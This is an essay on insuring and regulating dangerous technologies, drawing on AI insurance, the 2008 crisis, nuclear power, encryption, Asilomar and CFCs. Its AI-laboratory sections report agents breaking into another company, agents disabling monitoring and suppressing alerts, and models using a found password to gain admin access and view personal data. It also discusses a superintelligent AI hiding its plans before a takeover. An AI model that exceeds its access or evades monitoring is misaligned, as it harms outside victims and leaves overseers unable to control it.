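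Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers often ended up covering it without charging for it. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard policies for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, damage and claims such as defamation "arising out of" such systems (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). One lawyer has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions (quoted in Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By August, there were 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force, and no state-approved product replaced the lost cover, according to Rosanes (2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

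Insurers are wary partly because AI failures can happen all at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system that passes an entire run of faulty products before anyone notices. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about $10 million in an average year and rarely more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same AI model and it fails for everyone together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs about fifty times as much in reserve.

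These exclusions may be the first step towards pricing AI risk properly. Lyons compares them with the exclusions insurers wrote for hacking about twenty years ago, which led to a booming market in separate cyber policies. Something similar is already happening with AI. In October the startup Harbor raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). So insurers will probably learn to price ordinary AI accidents and charge careful users less.

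Catastrophes are much harder to insure. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was far lower. Either amount is tiny compared with the losses AI companies themselves describe. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, it warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. A single $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all of that capital, which insurers also need to cover hurricanes and house fires.

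Trout wants the government to make frontier AI companies buy insurance that covers only catastrophes, ideally from an insurer they own jointly, as nuclear operators do. He would not let a company meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer that the company alone owns. OpenAI has considered setting one up. A captive leaves the risk with the same owners, so nobody independent checks how careful they are. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although it didn't fund his paper. He admits that the nuclear industry already had liability insurance when Three Mile Island melted down. His proposal would give insurers a financial reason to inspect the laboratories, but it can't make the industry pay for losses beyond what the insurers can cover.

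### Banks had every reason to be careful

Companies might avoid catastrophic risks because a catastrophe would destroy them too. Alan Greenspan, who ran America's central bank from 1987 to 2006, expected this of banks. He thought they would protect their own shareholders better than any regulator could.

By 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers held about $30 of assets for every $1 of its shareholders' money, so a fall of just over 3% in the assets' value could wipe out the shareholders. House prices fell nationwide, and Lehman went bankrupt in September. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage investments, and those losses came at the same time. The government eventually committed up to $182 billion to rescue it. In October, Greenspan told Congress that he was "in a state of shocked disbelief" and had found a flaw in his view of how the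 world works.

The banks' managers had strong reasons to keep their firms alive, but they also had reasons to ignore the danger. They earned bonuses every year from bets that would go wrong only occasionally, and a bank that stayed out while its rivals made money looked foolish. Some economists blame the government instead, because lenders expected it to rescue them. If an AI laboratory becomes essential to the economy or the army, its investors may expect a rescue as well.

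After the 2008 financial crisis, public reaction eventually corrected some of the banks' mistakes, and regulators made banks hold more capital. US unemployment reached 10% in 2009 and took six years to fall back to 5%. The crisis was terrible for millions of people, but the economy recovered and governments could write better rules afterwards.

### Near misses at the AI laboratories

The July break-in at Hugging Face tested how quickly outsiders can correct an AI company. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI's own account is that it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The correction therefore began because the victim was a technology company that could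 detect the attack, which a small clinic might never have noticed.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, arguing that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 to the public. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, and says the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026)). OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state has singled it out for a problem every major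 laboratory has identified (the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026)).

The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. The state's request for court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices is more promising. Such an order doesn't depend on how much OpenAI owns, so it avoids the judgment-proof problem. The state also didn't have to wait for a catastrophe to request one, since the break-in did little lasting damage. But the state took four months to file the case, and a ruling could take years, while a new frontier model comes out every few months.

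The stock market has also made some information public. Companies that sell shares must tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue those that don't. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports Anthropic's disclosure in its filing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. The incidents support OpenAI's point that it isn't the only company with the problem.

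Outside experts can correct a company only if they see enough to judge it. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

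Anthropic's decision to let critics see private evidence is a good sign, as is METR's publication of an unflattering verdict. But customers, insurers and investors who read only the public version would have been too confident. METR also doubted that its own methods would detect a higher risk. If today's models are safe mostly because they are weak, they will lose that protection as they improve, and people outside the companies building them may not notice.

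### Is it worth waiting for a small disaster?

Scott Alexander thinks political reaction is stronger than its critics assume. In an August post about open-weight models on Astral Codex Ten, he argued that the public hates to prepare for a disaster but loves to react to one, and often overreacts. His examples are the September 11 attacks, Covid and the break-in at Hugging Face. In his view, people who warn of a danger have limited political influence and waste it by demanding sacrifices that the public will gladly make a year later. He would therefore act in advance only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

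By this test, he would not spend political influence on banning open-weight models to prevent hacking. He expects criminals to use the models to steal billions of dollars, people to panic, and the government to step in long before the internet collapses. He accepts that this sounds callous. He also thinks that defenders with free models might succeed, and that supporters of open models deserve the chance to find out.

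This is mostly right about hacking. Companies can restore data from backups, patch their software and compensate customers, as they did after earlier waves of attacks. Some harm is permanent, for example if patients die because a hospital's computers stop working, but a country can survive a bad month of hacking and learn from it. Alexander's weakest assumption is that a ban would still help by then. Criminals would already have downloaded the old models, so a ban would only keep better ones away from them.

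By contrast, he doesn't expect society to react in time to a takeover by superintelligent AI. A clever enemy hides its plans until it is ready, as Japan did before attacking Pearl Harbor, and a superintelligent AI would hide them better. Researchers might also need years to prepare, and they wouldn't have that long between the warning and the attack.

The incidents of 2026 complicate this argument, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company while they were still weak enough to get caught. People may therefore get a small disaster before a takeover after all. But the warnings may become harder to see. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Anthropic says in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that it may become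 less able to measure their alignment. Alexander's rule therefore favours acting on today's warnings about misalignment, since later ones may never come, but how much action they justify still depends on how likely a takeover is.

Public reaction has also been less dependable than Alexander suggests. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after September 11, but the American government missed its own deadline for new rules on dangerous virus experiments even after Covid had killed millions of people. After the Hugging Face break-in, attorneys general from several states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), but by early December Congress had passed no law in response. A small disaster makes action more likely, but the action may not be wise. The strong reaction to Three Mile Island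 helped to stop the construction of nuclear plants that would have replaced coal, which kills far more people.

### Would bioterrorism give a warning?

Alexander is less sure about bioterrorism. He points out that most bioterrorists are incompetent, and that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. Familiar weapons such as anthrax and ricin don't spread from person to person. He expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, so anthrax letters might kill two people instead of one. He thinks the government would then panic and ban everything before anyone could wipe out a town.

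The best objection, which he raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. The table shows how much the frequency of attempts matters, assuming that they happen at random.

| Attempts per year | Chance of a warning if the gap is 6 months | Chance of a warning if the gap is 2 years |
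|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 22% | 63% |
| Five | 92% | Over 99% |

If attempts stay rare and AI improves quickly, the most likely result is no warning. For Alexander's reply to work within six months, attempted attacks would have to become about ten times as common, and the public would have to live with the additional attempts.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because a warning only helps if people recognise it. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't realise it was a biological attack. Two years later the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001, and although the attack was obvious, the FBI took almost seven years to name the man it held responsible. If an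 AI model helped an attacker kill two people instead of one, the attack would look much like earlier ones, and investigators might not find out about the model's role for years.

The danger from a contagious disease can also increase abruptly. Suppose each infected person passes a virus to 0.9 others on average. Ten initial cases will lead to about 100 in total before the outbreak dies out. If the average is 1.1, the outbreak can keep growing, and it could infect about 18% of the population if nobody changed their behaviour. A fairly small improvement in the virus would turn a local incident into a pandemic, so the first successful attack might be catastrophic.

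Alexander's last reply is that AI-assisted hacking will alarm governments into acting on open models before anyone uses one for bioterrorism. That is plausible, but they might respond with rules about hacking that would do little to prevent bioterrorism.

Bioterrorism is therefore closer to AI takeover than to hacking, at least for contagious pathogens. This doesn't mean that governments should ban open-weight models now, and Alexander may be right that a campaign for a ban would fail. But he doesn't object to good policies that happen to hinder open models, and many defences against pandemics don't affect the models at all. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying, and health officials can test sewage for new viruses. Neither step requires a fight with supporters of open models, so there is no political reason to delay them until after an attack.

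## Why might a default that sounds reckless still be right?

Sensible-sounding ideas have a mixed record in technology policy. Most people once assumed that software companies should keep their flaws secret and that officials should set air fares. The policies that replaced these sounded riskier but mostly worked better. Restricting a technology early also seems sensible when a warning might come too late, so anyone who wants an exception for AI or engineered pathogens has to consider whether they are making the same sort of mistake.

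### Giving openness the benefit of the doubt

Open source would have sounded absurd to a software executive in the 1980s. A company would let rivals copy its most valuable product, rely on volunteers who could leave at any time, and show criminals how its programs worked. Richard Ngo thinks people take open source's success for granted and forget how counter-intuitive it once was. He wants a strong prior in favour of it, meaning a presumption held before looking at the evidence in a new case.

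When a policy succeeds despite sounding reckless, that is unusually good evidence for it, because people usually keep such a policy only if its results persuade sceptics. They may keep a sensible-sounding policy for decades without checking whether it works. The success of open source also shows that some of the usual objections to openness have been wrong before, which is a reason to trust them less when somebody repeats them.

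Suppose critics want to restrict 100 technologies, and only 10 are too dangerous to share. The critics can make a convincing case against 8 of those 10, but also against 18 of the 90 safe ones. Of the 26 technologies with a convincing case against them, only 8, or 31%, are dangerous. Someone who has heard a convincing argument should therefore still think the technology is probably safe to share. But they might be right to restrict it anyway if the danger is a pandemic rather than more spam, because a 31% chance of a pandemic is intolerable.

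In the online discussion of Ngo's argument, one reader asked why anyone should still favour open source after accepting that AI is different from earlier technologies. Open source earned its reputation mainly by speeding up progress. If advanced AI is dangerous because it is progressing too fast, that record is a reason to worry. The record also doesn't show that open code is hard for states or terrorists to misuse. Someone else replied that a strong prior should make people more sceptical of any claim that this time is different.

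A default's good record should raise the standard of proof for an exception, but it can't outweigh proof that meets that standard. If a restaurant has served excellent food for thirty years, its customers have some reason to doubt a rumour about rats in the kitchen. Once an inspector has found the rats, that record is no longer a reason for doubt.

Even the wider claim that technology deserves a favourable prior is open to doubt. Another participant noted that technology could have made people much better off overall even if most individual technologies hadn't, because vaccines, fertiliser and a few other inventions might account for most of the gain. The same person was grateful for agriculture today but unsure that they would have been in the Bronze Age.

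### Dread and the yearly death toll

People's fears of technology also err in fairly predictable ways. In *The perception gap*, the psychologist Slovic (2012) reports that the public consistently sees nuclear power and nuclear waste as very risky, and sees medical X-rays and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, as much less risky. Most radiation experts think the public overestimates the danger of nuclear power and waste and underestimates that of X-rays and radon. The US government estimates that radon causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year, but radon has never provoked anything like the protests against nuclear power.

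In the late 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both put nuclear power first, but a group of experts put it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths, while other people's depended heavily on dread. Dread was strongest for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, deadly, potentially catastrophic and unfair to the people exposed to them.

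In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization* (2019), Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues tried to separate dread of nuclear power from concern about its measured risk, using an experiment with 1,226 Americans. According to Carnegie Mellon University, both groups of participants had the same risk statistics. The researchers estimated that dread led people to choose 40% less nuclear generation for 2050 than they otherwise would have. Some participants may simply have distrusted the statistics.

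Dread still shouldn't be dismissed as a bias, because it is a reasonable prompt to find out what a technology could do in an abnormal year, even though it is a poor guide to how many people the technology kills in a normal one. The qualities that produce dread are close to the features that make a technology extreme, and a ranking by yearly deaths can miss them. In 1979, such a ranking would have put nuclear weapons near the bottom, because nobody had used one in war since 1945.

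### Where economists and the public disagree

Many people also find it hard to believe that markets can solve problems better than direct rules. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared 41 prominent economists' responses to 19 policy statements with responses from surveys of about 1,000 American households. The share who agreed with a statement differed between the two groups by 35 percentage points on average. The gap was generally widest where the economists agreed most with one another.

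| Statement | Economists who agreed | Public who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Taxing carbon costs less than setting standards for cars | 93% | 23% |
| The North American free trade deal left Americans better off | 95% | 46% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 11% | 76% |
| School vouchers would benefit most students | 51% | 56% |

People may disagree with economists about the carbon tax because they distrust the government, more than because they know less. When Sapienza and Zingales told people that nearly all experts favoured the tax, support rose only from 23% to 26%. They then asked people who preferred car standards whether they would switch if the government promised to cut their other taxes to make up for a petrol tax. Only 17% would. About half of the rest said they didn't trust the government to return the money. That is a reasonable doubt about politicians, and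 Sapienza and Zingales suspect that the economists had assumed the refund would happen.

Economists could also be biased, since they tend to have good incomes and secure jobs. Caplan (2002), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, tested whether such self-interest could fully explain the gap between economists' beliefs and the public's, and decisively rejected the idea.

A smaller comparison about a decade later, described in the Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ*, found an average gap of 25 points, though its public sample had only 100 people. Among those with an opinion, 80% of the public and 7% of the economists thought a law against price gouging by large companies would serve the economy well. The economists weren't always keener on free markets. A larger share of them than of the public thought that banning junk food advertising would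 reduce child obesity.

These surveys are a good reason to trust economists about trade and petrol prices, but they are much weaker support for leaving extreme technologies to the market, because none of the statements were about a catastrophe. The widest gap was over a tax on pollution, which economists like because it makes polluters pay for the harm they do to bystanders. An economist who favours that tax has no reason to think an AI company should be free to endanger strangers without paying.

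### Encryption as a munition

Encryption is a clear case where the US government treated a technology as exceptional and then changed its mind. In the early 1990s American companies generally couldn't export strong encryption without a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recall that officials also proposed "backdoors" that would let the government read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts to argue that the government was restricting speech.

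To comply, Netscape made a version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and a weaker one with 40-bit keys for export. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French student found the right one in eight days by trying them on borrowed computers. There are about 300 trillion trillion times as many 128-bit keys, so the same machines would have needed far longer than the age of the universe to find one.

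The rules therefore left foreign shoppers and businesses with weak protection, while criminals could download strong encryption that was already online. Court rulings and new White House policies had removed most of the controls by 2000. Strong encryption now protects online banking and shopping, which hardly existed when officials were weighing the drawbacks of the rules.

Some of the harm appeared 15 years after the government had largely abandoned the exception. Programmers had left support for the weak export keys in their software, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using them.

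The officials were right that criminals would use strong encryption. Criminals do hide their messages with it, and ransomware gangs use it to lock hospitals out of their own files. But in 2024, after Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks, US officials advised people to use encrypted messaging. The government had badly underestimated how much everyone else would need encryption.

Congress chose a narrower exception for information about bombs. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime, so prosecutors could still charge accomplices without threatening chemistry teachers.

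Officials can mistake an ordinary dual-use technology for an extreme one, as they did with encryption. But encryption never had a worst case comparable to a pandemic, so its history can't show that openness is safe for extreme technologies.

### Nuclear power and the coal that replaced it

Nuclear power is a harder test because a reactor accident can do a lot of damage. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares energy sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

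| Source | Estimated deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure is an assumed total of 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, divided by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that reactors produced between 1965 and 2021. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths came from the stress and disruption of the evacuation, an emergency precaution, rather than from radiation.

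Other estimates of Chernobyl's death toll are much higher. If it eventually kills 60,000 people, the nuclear figure rises to about 0.64, which is still less than a thirtieth of coal's. Nuclear power would need to have killed about 2.4 million people to match coal. The coal figure is probably too low for most of the world, because it comes from European power plants with good pollution controls.

Such averages can mislead because a single disaster can change them greatly. In 1975 the Banqiao dam in China failed and killed about 171,000 people. Without that failure, hydropower's death rate would be 0.04 instead of 1.3. Nuclear power's rate could be misleadingly low if its worst accident hasn't happened yet. But an accident as deadly as Banqiao would raise it only to about 1.8, which is still below the rate for gas.

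The comparison leaves out the danger that civilian nuclear programmes help countries build weapons. India made its first nuclear explosive, tested in 1974, with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A single nuclear war could make the figures in the table irrelevant. This danger is a good argument for inspections and fuel controls, but a weak one for closing power stations in a country that is already under inspection and has no plans to build a bomb.

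After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany quickly shut about half its nuclear capacity, and it closed its last reactors in 2023. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data from power plants to predict how each would have run without the 2011 closures. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. A 2019 draft by Jarvis and colleagues had given a higher figure, about $12 billion, and the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported that draft's death toll.

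A rough calculation gives a similar number of deaths. The 2011 closures reduced Germany's nuclear generation by about 40 terawatt-hours a year. If coal had replaced all of it, at 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, about 1,000 more people would have died each year. Both figures rely on research into the same kind of pollution, so one doesn't independently confirm the other.

Estimates for the whole phase-out vary more. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimate 5,800 avoidable deaths, while the campaign group WePlanet puts the total above 24,000. WePlanet wrongly says its figure is about six times the most pessimistic estimate for Chernobyl, since some Chernobyl estimates are in the tens of thousands. Even 5,800 deaths is more than twice Our World in Data's combined toll for Chernobyl and Fukushima.

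Supporters of the phase-out could reply that it prevented an accident that might have been far worse, but the closures are hard to defend on expected cost alone. Suppose such an accident would cost Germany €500 billion. Preventing it would justify a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year only if the eight reactors that closed in 2011 would otherwise have had one such accident every 60 to 170 years. By 2021, reactors worldwide had run for a combined 19,000 years or so, with two disasters on that scale. At that rate, eight reactors would have one about every 1,200 years. The closures could still make sense if German reactors were much more dangerous than average, or if Germans would pay a great deal extra to avoid a catastrophe.

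Even so, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey that Deschenes (2022) mentions in *Out of phase*. He suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, especially if they remember the fear after Chernobyl, whereas doctors can't trace a death from lung disease to a particular coal plant, so the family doesn't connect it to energy policy.

Fear of nuclear power may have made the remaining reactors more dangerous. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that construction delays after Chernobyl kept older, less safe plants running for longer. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports estimates that Chernobyl led to 389 fewer plants and that democracies lost more than 318 million years of life as a result. Those estimates assume that construction would have continued on its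 earlier trend. But American utilities had been cancelling reactors for years before the accident because of rising costs and weak demand, so Chernobyl's effect was probably smaller.

In June 2026 a group of former plant managers told the German government that restarting reactors was "technically feasible and sensible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). They may be right, but engineers have been dismantling the plants and a restart becomes harder every year, so a country that closes a safe power station by mistake may be unable to reopen it.

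### Asilomar and the rules that loosened

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 Berg and other leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments.

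In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the experiments. They matched the precautions to the suspected danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. In 1976, the US government turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

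Scientists then tested the fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice, which is about the easiest way for such an organism to cause an infection. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The government began to relax its rules within three years, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments were exempt from them.

The precautions made some useful research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, because it couldn't use a secure enough laboratory at home. The experiment failed. A rival team in California made the gene chemically, a method the strictest rules didn't cover, and got bacteria to produce human insulin that same year. Diabetics could buy it from 1982. James Watson, one of the discoverers of the structure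 of DNA, signed the 1974 appeal and later regretted it.

Even so, this was a good way to make an exception. The biologists had little evidence either way in 1974, and waiting delayed their work by a few years. They also arranged the rules in steps, so officials could loosen them gradually as the evidence improved.

Exceptions seem to end sooner when the people they harm know they are being harmed. Biologists could see which experiments they were missing, and software companies could count the foreign sales they were losing. They complained, and the rules changed. People whose health is harmed by a nuclear phase-out don't know that they are among the victims, so they have never formed a lobby.

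### The ozone layer

All these cases favour the default, but critics of restriction have an advantage when they choose examples. People can eventually see when a government has banned something harmless, but a ban that stops something dangerous in time may look just as unnecessary, because nothing happens.

In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled a new refrigerant and blew out a candle with it to show that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable, unlike the chemicals then used in refrigerators. The gas was a chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC, and manufacturers later put CFCs in spray cans as well. Hardly anybody feared them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light.

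Manufacturers said the theory that CFCs destroy ozone was speculative, but the United States banned the chemicals in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured serious damage to the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, and later tightened the limits into a near-total ban. A 2009 simulation by NASA scientists suggested that without such controls, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065, and people in cities such as Washington would have got sunburnt in about five minutes. Instead, the ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040.

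CFCs met most of the conditions for an extreme technology. The harm was global, lasted for decades and affected people who had never bought a refrigerator. Manufacturers had little market incentive to stop making them, and customers couldn't see the damage. The case also shows that people can be far too relaxed about a technology that seems boring, even though their fear of a frightening one may be exaggerated.

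### Choosing a fair sample

A one-sided list can mislead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that scientists warn about 100 technologies and are right about 20. Governments restrict 15 of the 20 dangerous technologies and 40 of the 80 harmless ones, and every restriction works. None of the 55 restricted technologies then causes a disaster. A historian who counts all 55 as false alarms will be wrong about 15 of them, or 27%.

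A historian who studies only disasters will make the opposite mistake. All five disasters will have come from technologies that governments left alone, so restriction will look wise every time. The historian will overlook the 40 harmless technologies that governments also left alone.

A fair sample needs cases of all four kinds.

| | Governments restricted it | Governments left it alone |
|---|---|---|
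| The danger was real | CFCs | Leaded petrol for about 50 years |
| The danger was small or absent | Recombinant DNA | The Large Hadron Collider |

Midgley also helped to invent leaded petrol. Several workers who made it died of lead poisoning in 1924, but a committee appointed by the US government found no good grounds to ban it, and drivers kept burning it for decades. The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it started in 2008, a few people sued because they feared it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years, and the operators went ahead.

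Researchers should choose cases by what people knew when they had to decide, without looking at how things turned out. They could list every technology that a national academy or a group of leading scientists publicly warned about in a given period, and follow them all. They would also need a second list of technologies that did great harm without any early warning, such as CFCs, which nobody warned about for their first forty years.

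It can still be hard to tell a successful restriction from a false alarm. Before 2000, programmers worried that computers that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Businesses and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries also used software that Americans had already repaired. We can't observe what would have happened if governments had ignored the ozone layer, so the evidence there has to come from chemistry and atmospheric measurements.

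In 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases for the European Environment Agency that critics of precaution had cited as false alarms. They concluded that only four were genuine false alarms. In many of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or governments had never acted on the warning. The agency favours precaution, and a reviewer less sympathetic to precaution might have counted some of the unresolved cases as false alarms. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any list of false alarms whose compiler hasn't checked each case.

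A fair count would also weigh each mistake by the harm it did. One missed catastrophe could outweigh dozens of needless restrictions, but the harm from restrictions has to include victims nobody can name, such as those who died from German coal smoke. The cases also need sorting by the features that make a technology extreme. CFCs did their damage slowly and came from a few manufacturers, so governments had time to negotiate and knew whom to regulate. That success is weak evidence about a pathogen that one person could release and that would spread worldwide in months. Recombinant DNA is a closer comparison, since people feared that kind of escape, but it is only one reassuring case.

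## Should governments restrict a technology before harm is shown?

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had no proof that the drug caused serious harm. But American law required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it, and she kept asking for better evidence. In late 1961 doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States.

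Kelsey knew roughly what evidence to ask for, because doctors had been testing drugs for decades. Officials who want to restrict a new technology in the same way often don't know what to test.

### Too early or too late

Officials who write rules early have to guess where the danger will come from. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that when Anthropic, his company, commits itself to a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. Anthropic can revise its list much more easily than a legislature could revise a law.

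Early rules can also become obsolete. Winter and Bullock mention the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote for digital tape recorders, but people soon copied music on personal computers instead. California nearly made a similar mistake with SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it that September. The bill's cutoff would have been out of date within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best models of its day, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

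Stigler's warning that firms shape the rules that govern them is especially relevant to early regulation, because existing companies can lobby before their potential competitors exist.

Waiting has its own problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could have restricted cars easily, but hardly anyone foresaw smog and sprawling suburbs. By 1960 the smog was obvious, but millions of people had bought houses they could reach only by car.

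The dilemma favours neither early nor late regulation. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and policies that people can still correct when they discover a mistake. By that standard, offering a model only through a company's own servers is fairly safe, because the company can withdraw it next week, which it couldn't do if it had published the weights. The difficulty of controlling a technology once it is widely used is also more serious for extreme technologies than it was for cars, because cities eventually reduced their smog, but a society might not recover from an engineered pandemic.

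### How slowly should a dangerous technology spread?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models when it is better to adopt a promising technology slowly. In the model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might cause a disaster, which would damage every sector using it, and some of those sectors could not switch back.

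A sector should switch once the extra output it gains each year is worth more than the expected loss:

N − O > μ × λ × η × L

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies. μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, and λ is the yearly chance that it strikes if it is coming. η is the chance that the sector gets stuck with the new technology, and L is the total a stuck sector would lose from then on.

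In the example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so the expected loss is 0.5% of L per year. Even in the safest sector, getting stuck would destroy value equal to 50 years of current output, so the expected annual loss is a quarter of a year's output. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so nobody should adopt it yet. But by Bayes' rule, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40, while the new technology improves relative to the old one.

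With the old technology improving by 2% a year, their formula gives the following dates.

| Yearly improvement of the new technology | Safest sectors should adopt after | Most dangerous sectors should adopt after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 18 years | 43 years |
| 3.8% | 9 years | 59 years |

A technology that improves faster should start spreading sooner but take longer to reach every sector, because the damage it could do grows with its abilities. At the faster rate, the most dangerous sectors would lose the equivalent of 2,050 years of current output if they were stuck with the technology, compared with 336 years at the slower rate. Much of the benefit is also so far in the future that a delay now loses relatively little of it. If the damage would be small compared with the benefits, however, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

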